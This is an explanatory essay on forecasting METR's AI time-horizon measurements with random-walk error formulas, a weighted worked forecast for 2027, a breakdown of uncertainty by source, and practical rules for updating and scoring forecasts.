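Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured the errors of simple cost extrapolations for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer. For each past year, they forecast later costs using only a short window of data up to that year, then compared them with the actual costs. A window of five yearly changes gave them 8,212 forecasts.

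Their basic model is a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of the cost, y, changes each year by an average amount μ plus a random shock:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + shock

In this random walk model, shocks accumulate, so after a technology has an unusually good year, the next forecast starts from the new, lower cost. Someone who fits an ordinary trend line assumes instead that costs will return to the line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

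To forecast τ steps ahead, the forecaster takes the latest value and adds τ times the average of the last m changes. If K is the standard deviation of a shock, the variance of the error is:

error variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets comes from future shocks. Each step adds an independent shock, and their variances add up. This part would remain even if the forecaster knew the true average rate exactly. The τ²/m comes from having to estimate that rate. An average of m noisy changes has a variance of K²/m, and the forecast multiplies the average by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². The two parts are equal when τ equals m, and future shocks contribute more to the variance when the forecast covers fewer steps than the history.

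Suppose a forecaster has eight quarterly changes in a time horizon. For a forecast of two quarters, the bracket is 2 + 4/8 = 2.5. For four quarters, it is 4 + 16/8 = 6. Doubling the forecast period from two quarters to four therefore multiplies the error's standard deviation by √(6/2.5), or about 1.55. The share of the variance due to the uncertain rate rises from a fifth to a third.

The forecaster also has to estimate K from those same eight changes. This makes extreme errors more likely than a normal distribution implies, so the forecast should use a Student t distribution. With eight changes, an 80% interval then extends 1.41 standard deviations either side of the median, instead of 1.28.

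Real shocks aren't fully independent either. Farmer and Lafond found that good years tended to follow good years and bad years to follow bad ones. In their extended formula, a moderate amount of this dependence (θ = 0.5) would widen the six-month interval in the example by 17% and the twelve-month one by 25%.

A trend break is worse, because the formula assumes that the average rate is the same in the past and the future. If time horizons double every seven months for years and then start to double every 4.3 months, an extrapolation of the old rate will be too low by a factor of 2.1 after twelve months. More history makes the problem worse, because τ²/m shrinks as m grows and the forecaster becomes more certain of a rate that no longer applies.

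Farmer and Lafond didn't model breaks separately. Their data contained several, but they judged these too small and too rare to ruin the forecasts. AI progress may be less regular. In their data, technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. The cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest, by 0.84 a year in natural logarithms, and its yearly shocks had a standard deviation of 0.83. A time horizon that doubles every 4.3 months grows by 1.93 a year on the same scale, more than twice as fast as anything they studied. Their formula is a sound guide to how intervals should widen with time, but the size of the shocks has to be estimated from AI data.

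### A worked forecast of the time horizon

One example is a forecast of the longest 50% time horizon that METR will have published for a public model on its TH2 tasks by 20 May 2027 and by 20 November 2027. It starts from METR's November 2026 figure, which Faisal reports as about a working week, taken here as 40 hours.

Three doubling times are plausible. The long-run rate is seven months, METR's January estimate for models since 2023 is 4.3 months, and METR's November figure is 3.6 months.

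| Doubling time | Weight | After six months | After twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 20% | 1.8 times, 72 hours | 3.3 times, 131 hours |
| 4.3 months | 40% | 2.6 times, 105 hours | 6.9 times, 277 hours |
| 3.6 months | 40% | 3.2 times, 127 hours | 10.1 times, 403 hours |

The weights are illustrative and don't come from a formula. The two faster rates get most of the weight because they describe recent models. The slow rate gets a fifth because the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted for 2026 or 2027 could still happen.

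The starting value is itself uncertain. METR hasn't had time to build a record with the TH2 tasks, so the best guide to the size of the error is an earlier model that was still within the range of its test. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from about half the estimate to 2.3 times the estimate, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.37 in natural logarithms. Some of that error would affect the next model in the same way and cancel out, because both face the same tasks, but "about a working week" is vague and METR's next measurement will have noise of its own. A standard deviation of 0.4 is a reasonable allowance for all of this, and gives the starting value an 80% interval from 24 to 67 hours.

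Releases also come at irregular times. The forecast assumes the record-holding model in May will be six months newer than the one in November. The gap could be only four months if a company delays a launch or METR is slow to test the model. It could be eight if a strong model arrives just before the deadline. The calculation uses a standard deviation of 1.5 months for this gap.

For each doubling time, these assumptions produce a bell curve for the logarithm of the horizon. Adding the three curves together in proportion to their weights gives the full forecast:

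| Date | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2027 | 105 hours | 55 to 205 hours |
| 20 November 2027 | 285 hours | 120 to 605 hours |

The median is between two and three working weeks in May and about seven in November. The May interval extends 100 hours above the median but only 50 below it, which is normal for a quantity that grows by multiplication.

### Which uncertainty matters most

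The next table divides the total variance of the logarithm among the three sources, because variances add up, at least approximately, while standard deviations don't.

| Source | Share at six months | Share at twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 61% | 41% |
| Release timing | 23% | 16% |
| Doubling time | 16% | 43% |

Uncertainty about the starting value widens a six-month forecast far more than uncertainty about the doubling time, although most public argument is about the doubling time. Knowing the doubling time exactly would make the six-month forecast only slightly narrower. By twelve months, uncertainty about the doubling time matters as much as uncertainty about the starting value, because its effect on the logarithm of the forecast doubles while the effects of the other uncertainties stay the same.

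Changing the weights also affects the November forecast more than the May forecast. If the seven-month doubling time gets 50% of the weight and the others get 25% each, the median falls by 14% for May, to 90 hours, and by 30% for November, to 200 hours. Two people who disagree strongly about whether progress will slow can still make similar six-month forecasts.

The intervals above are probably a little too narrow. They assume smooth growth at each rate and, apart from the timing of releases, leave out the accumulating shocks that Farmer and Lafond describe. Adding a shock each quarter with a standard deviation of 0.2, another illustrative figure, widens the May interval to about 50 to 225 hours and the November interval to about 105 to 710 hours.

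They also apply only to the number METR will publish. ErnestScribbler estimates that a systematic error in the human timings could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would hardly affect a forecast scored against METR's own figures, because it would be in both the baseline and the outcome. For a forecast of how long the tasks truly take people, treating that factor as one standard deviation widens the May interval to roughly 30 to 370 hours.

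METR might also not publish a usable number. Its tasks must be single pieces of work that people can't simply divide up. As METR explains, a thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Forecasting a median of 285 hours for November 2027 therefore means assuming that METR will have enough indivisible tasks of around seven working weeks, with credible human times. The forecast question should state what happens if METR reports only that a model is above the measurable range. One sensible rule is to score that result as "above the stated limit" and compare it with the probability that the forecast gave to values above that limit.

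### Rules for making and keeping a forecast

The baseline contributes the most error over six months, so the most valuable habit at this range is to refresh it just before forecasting. A forecaster should check the date of the latest figure, its interval, and whether any stronger model has come out since. The baseline and the outcome must also come from the same version of the test. METR's January task set changed the estimates for some models by more than half of their old values, although METR described the improvement as worth a "slight change in the quantity being estimated".

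Forecasters should work in logarithms for time horizons, because errors in growth multiply. An interval of plus or minus 100 hours around 105 would include 5 hours, a level that agents passed long ago. For a similar reason, they should use log-odds for benchmark scores, and they should account for the highest achievable score before calculating the interval. Suppose the best score on a test is 50% and the forecaster expects a gain of 1.0 in log-odds, with an 80% interval from 0.2 to 1.8. If a perfect score is possible, the forecast is 73%, with an interval from 55% to 86%. If a tenth of the problems are broken, so that the highest achievable score is 90%, the forecast is about 69%, with an interval from about 54% to 80%. The limit lowers the top of the interval by six points and the bottom by about one, so forecasters who forget it will mostly err by predicting scores that are too high.

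A ceiling should come from an audit of the problems rather than from the bend in a fitted curve. METR declines to fit an S-curve to its time horizons because tiny differences in the early data can produce very different upper limits. The relevant limit for METR's results is the length of its longest tasks. Within weeks of the January task set's release, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described it as nearly saturated.

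The forecast question should specify the scaffold and the computing budget because either can change a score while the model stays the same. Specifying the scaffold can be hard, since even METR varies it between models. Its staff test each new model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold that suits it, such as Claude Code or Codex, and afterwards check whether the model had enough tokens. A forecast of METR's figure is therefore a forecast of how well the model performs with METR's best reasonable effort at setting it up. A company that tests agents on its own code can be stricter and record the scaffold, the effort setting, the number of attempts and the cost per task.

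Forecasts of capability and forecasts of use need separate baselines, as a pilot experiment by METR illustrates. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is a clean comparison of the two models, but only on a single task that a computer can score. Nobody worked without AI, so the experiment doesn't show how much either model helps compared with none. A firm whose developers spend half their time in reviews and meetings would also gain less. Someone who wants to forecast a team's output should measure it now and extrapolate from the team's own record.

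Updating on fixed dates, such as the first day of each quarter, helps a forecaster avoid overreacting to each release. If the forecaster expects METR's next reading to be 60 hours and it turns out to be 90, the difference is 0.41 in natural logarithms, about one standard deviation of the measurement error assumed above. That justifies a modest change to the baseline and almost none to the doubling time. Two or three high readings in a row would justify larger changes. News that changes the question itself, such as a new task set or a government order that takes a model off the market, is a reason to update between the fixed dates. The forecaster should keep old forecasts unaltered so that they can be scored.

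After each outcome, the forecaster should record the signed error in logarithms or log-odds and split it into the parts due to the baseline and to growth. These records are a better guide to interval width than the scatter of old points around a fitted line. Farmer and Lafond cite several studies in which intervals based on that scatter were too narrow, because a line fits the data that produced it better than it fits new data. Someone with no record yet can follow Farmer and Lafond's method and make forecasts from past dates, but should use the figures METR had published at the time, without its later revisions.

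### Should forecasts move up after 2026?

Most of the 2026 coding forecasts that can already be scored were too low, so forecasters may be tempted to raise the next one. Such biases can last a long time if nobody corrects them. Farmer and Lafond mention that experts' forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

There is also reason to expect the same error again, because AI may be speeding up AI research. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. According to Cotra, the company's policy sets that threshold at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra reads METR's assessment of Anthropic as evidence that the company has already crossed it.

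The main argument against a general upward shift is that updating the inputs already makes the correction. Cotra's January median of 24 hours was too low because she gave a lot of weight to the old trend. The forecast above starts from the higher level that models reached in November and gives 80% of its weight to the faster rates. METR calculated the fastest of those rates from models that companies built when AI was already helping them, so it includes at least some of the acceleration from that help. A further correction for 2026's misses would count the same surprise twice.

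Forecast errors have not always been in the same direction. Ryan Greenblatt allowed for faster progress in 2025 than occurred, then lowered his forecast after GPT-5 and was too low the next year. The figures in his August 2025 post now look like steady acceleration, with a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Anyone who shifts every forecast by the size of last year's error risks overcorrecting in the same way.

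Naam argues that forecasts of what agents can do in real work should be lowered. The original *AI 2027* scenario implied time horizons at 80% success more than 110 times as long as the figures OpenAI and Google have given for work inside the companies. This gap is a strong reason not to raise forecasts of practical use just because benchmark forecasts were too low. It matters less for forecasts of METR's own results, which have kept up with their recent trend.

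A simple formula shows how much of a past error to carry forward:

shift = average past error × n/(n + k)

Here n is the effective number of independent errors, and k is the variance of a single error divided by the variance of forecasters' lasting biases. If the standard deviation, in natural logarithms, is 0.5 for single errors and 0.2 for lasting biases, k is 0.25/0.04 = 6.25. An outcome of 40 hours against a median of 24 is an error of 0.51. If the misses of 2026 amount to one independent surprise, the shift is 0.07, which raises the next median by 7%. If they amount to three, the median rises by 18%. Both standard deviations are guesses, but for any plausible values, one year justifies only a small part of the correction people want to make. Even that part applies only to a forecaster who still uses last year's method.

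The possibility of further acceleration is better handled by widening the forecast's upper tail. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to a doubling time of two months and reduces the other three weights in proportion, the medians rise by less than 10%, to about 112 hours for May and 311 for November. The top of the 80% interval rises from 205 hours to about 260 for May, and from 605 to about 1,070 for November. The 10% weight is a matter of judgement, and METR reports that its own researchers and Anthropic's are both very unsure how to combine the evidence on acceleration. A forecaster considering a larger shift can record both versions and compare their scores in May.
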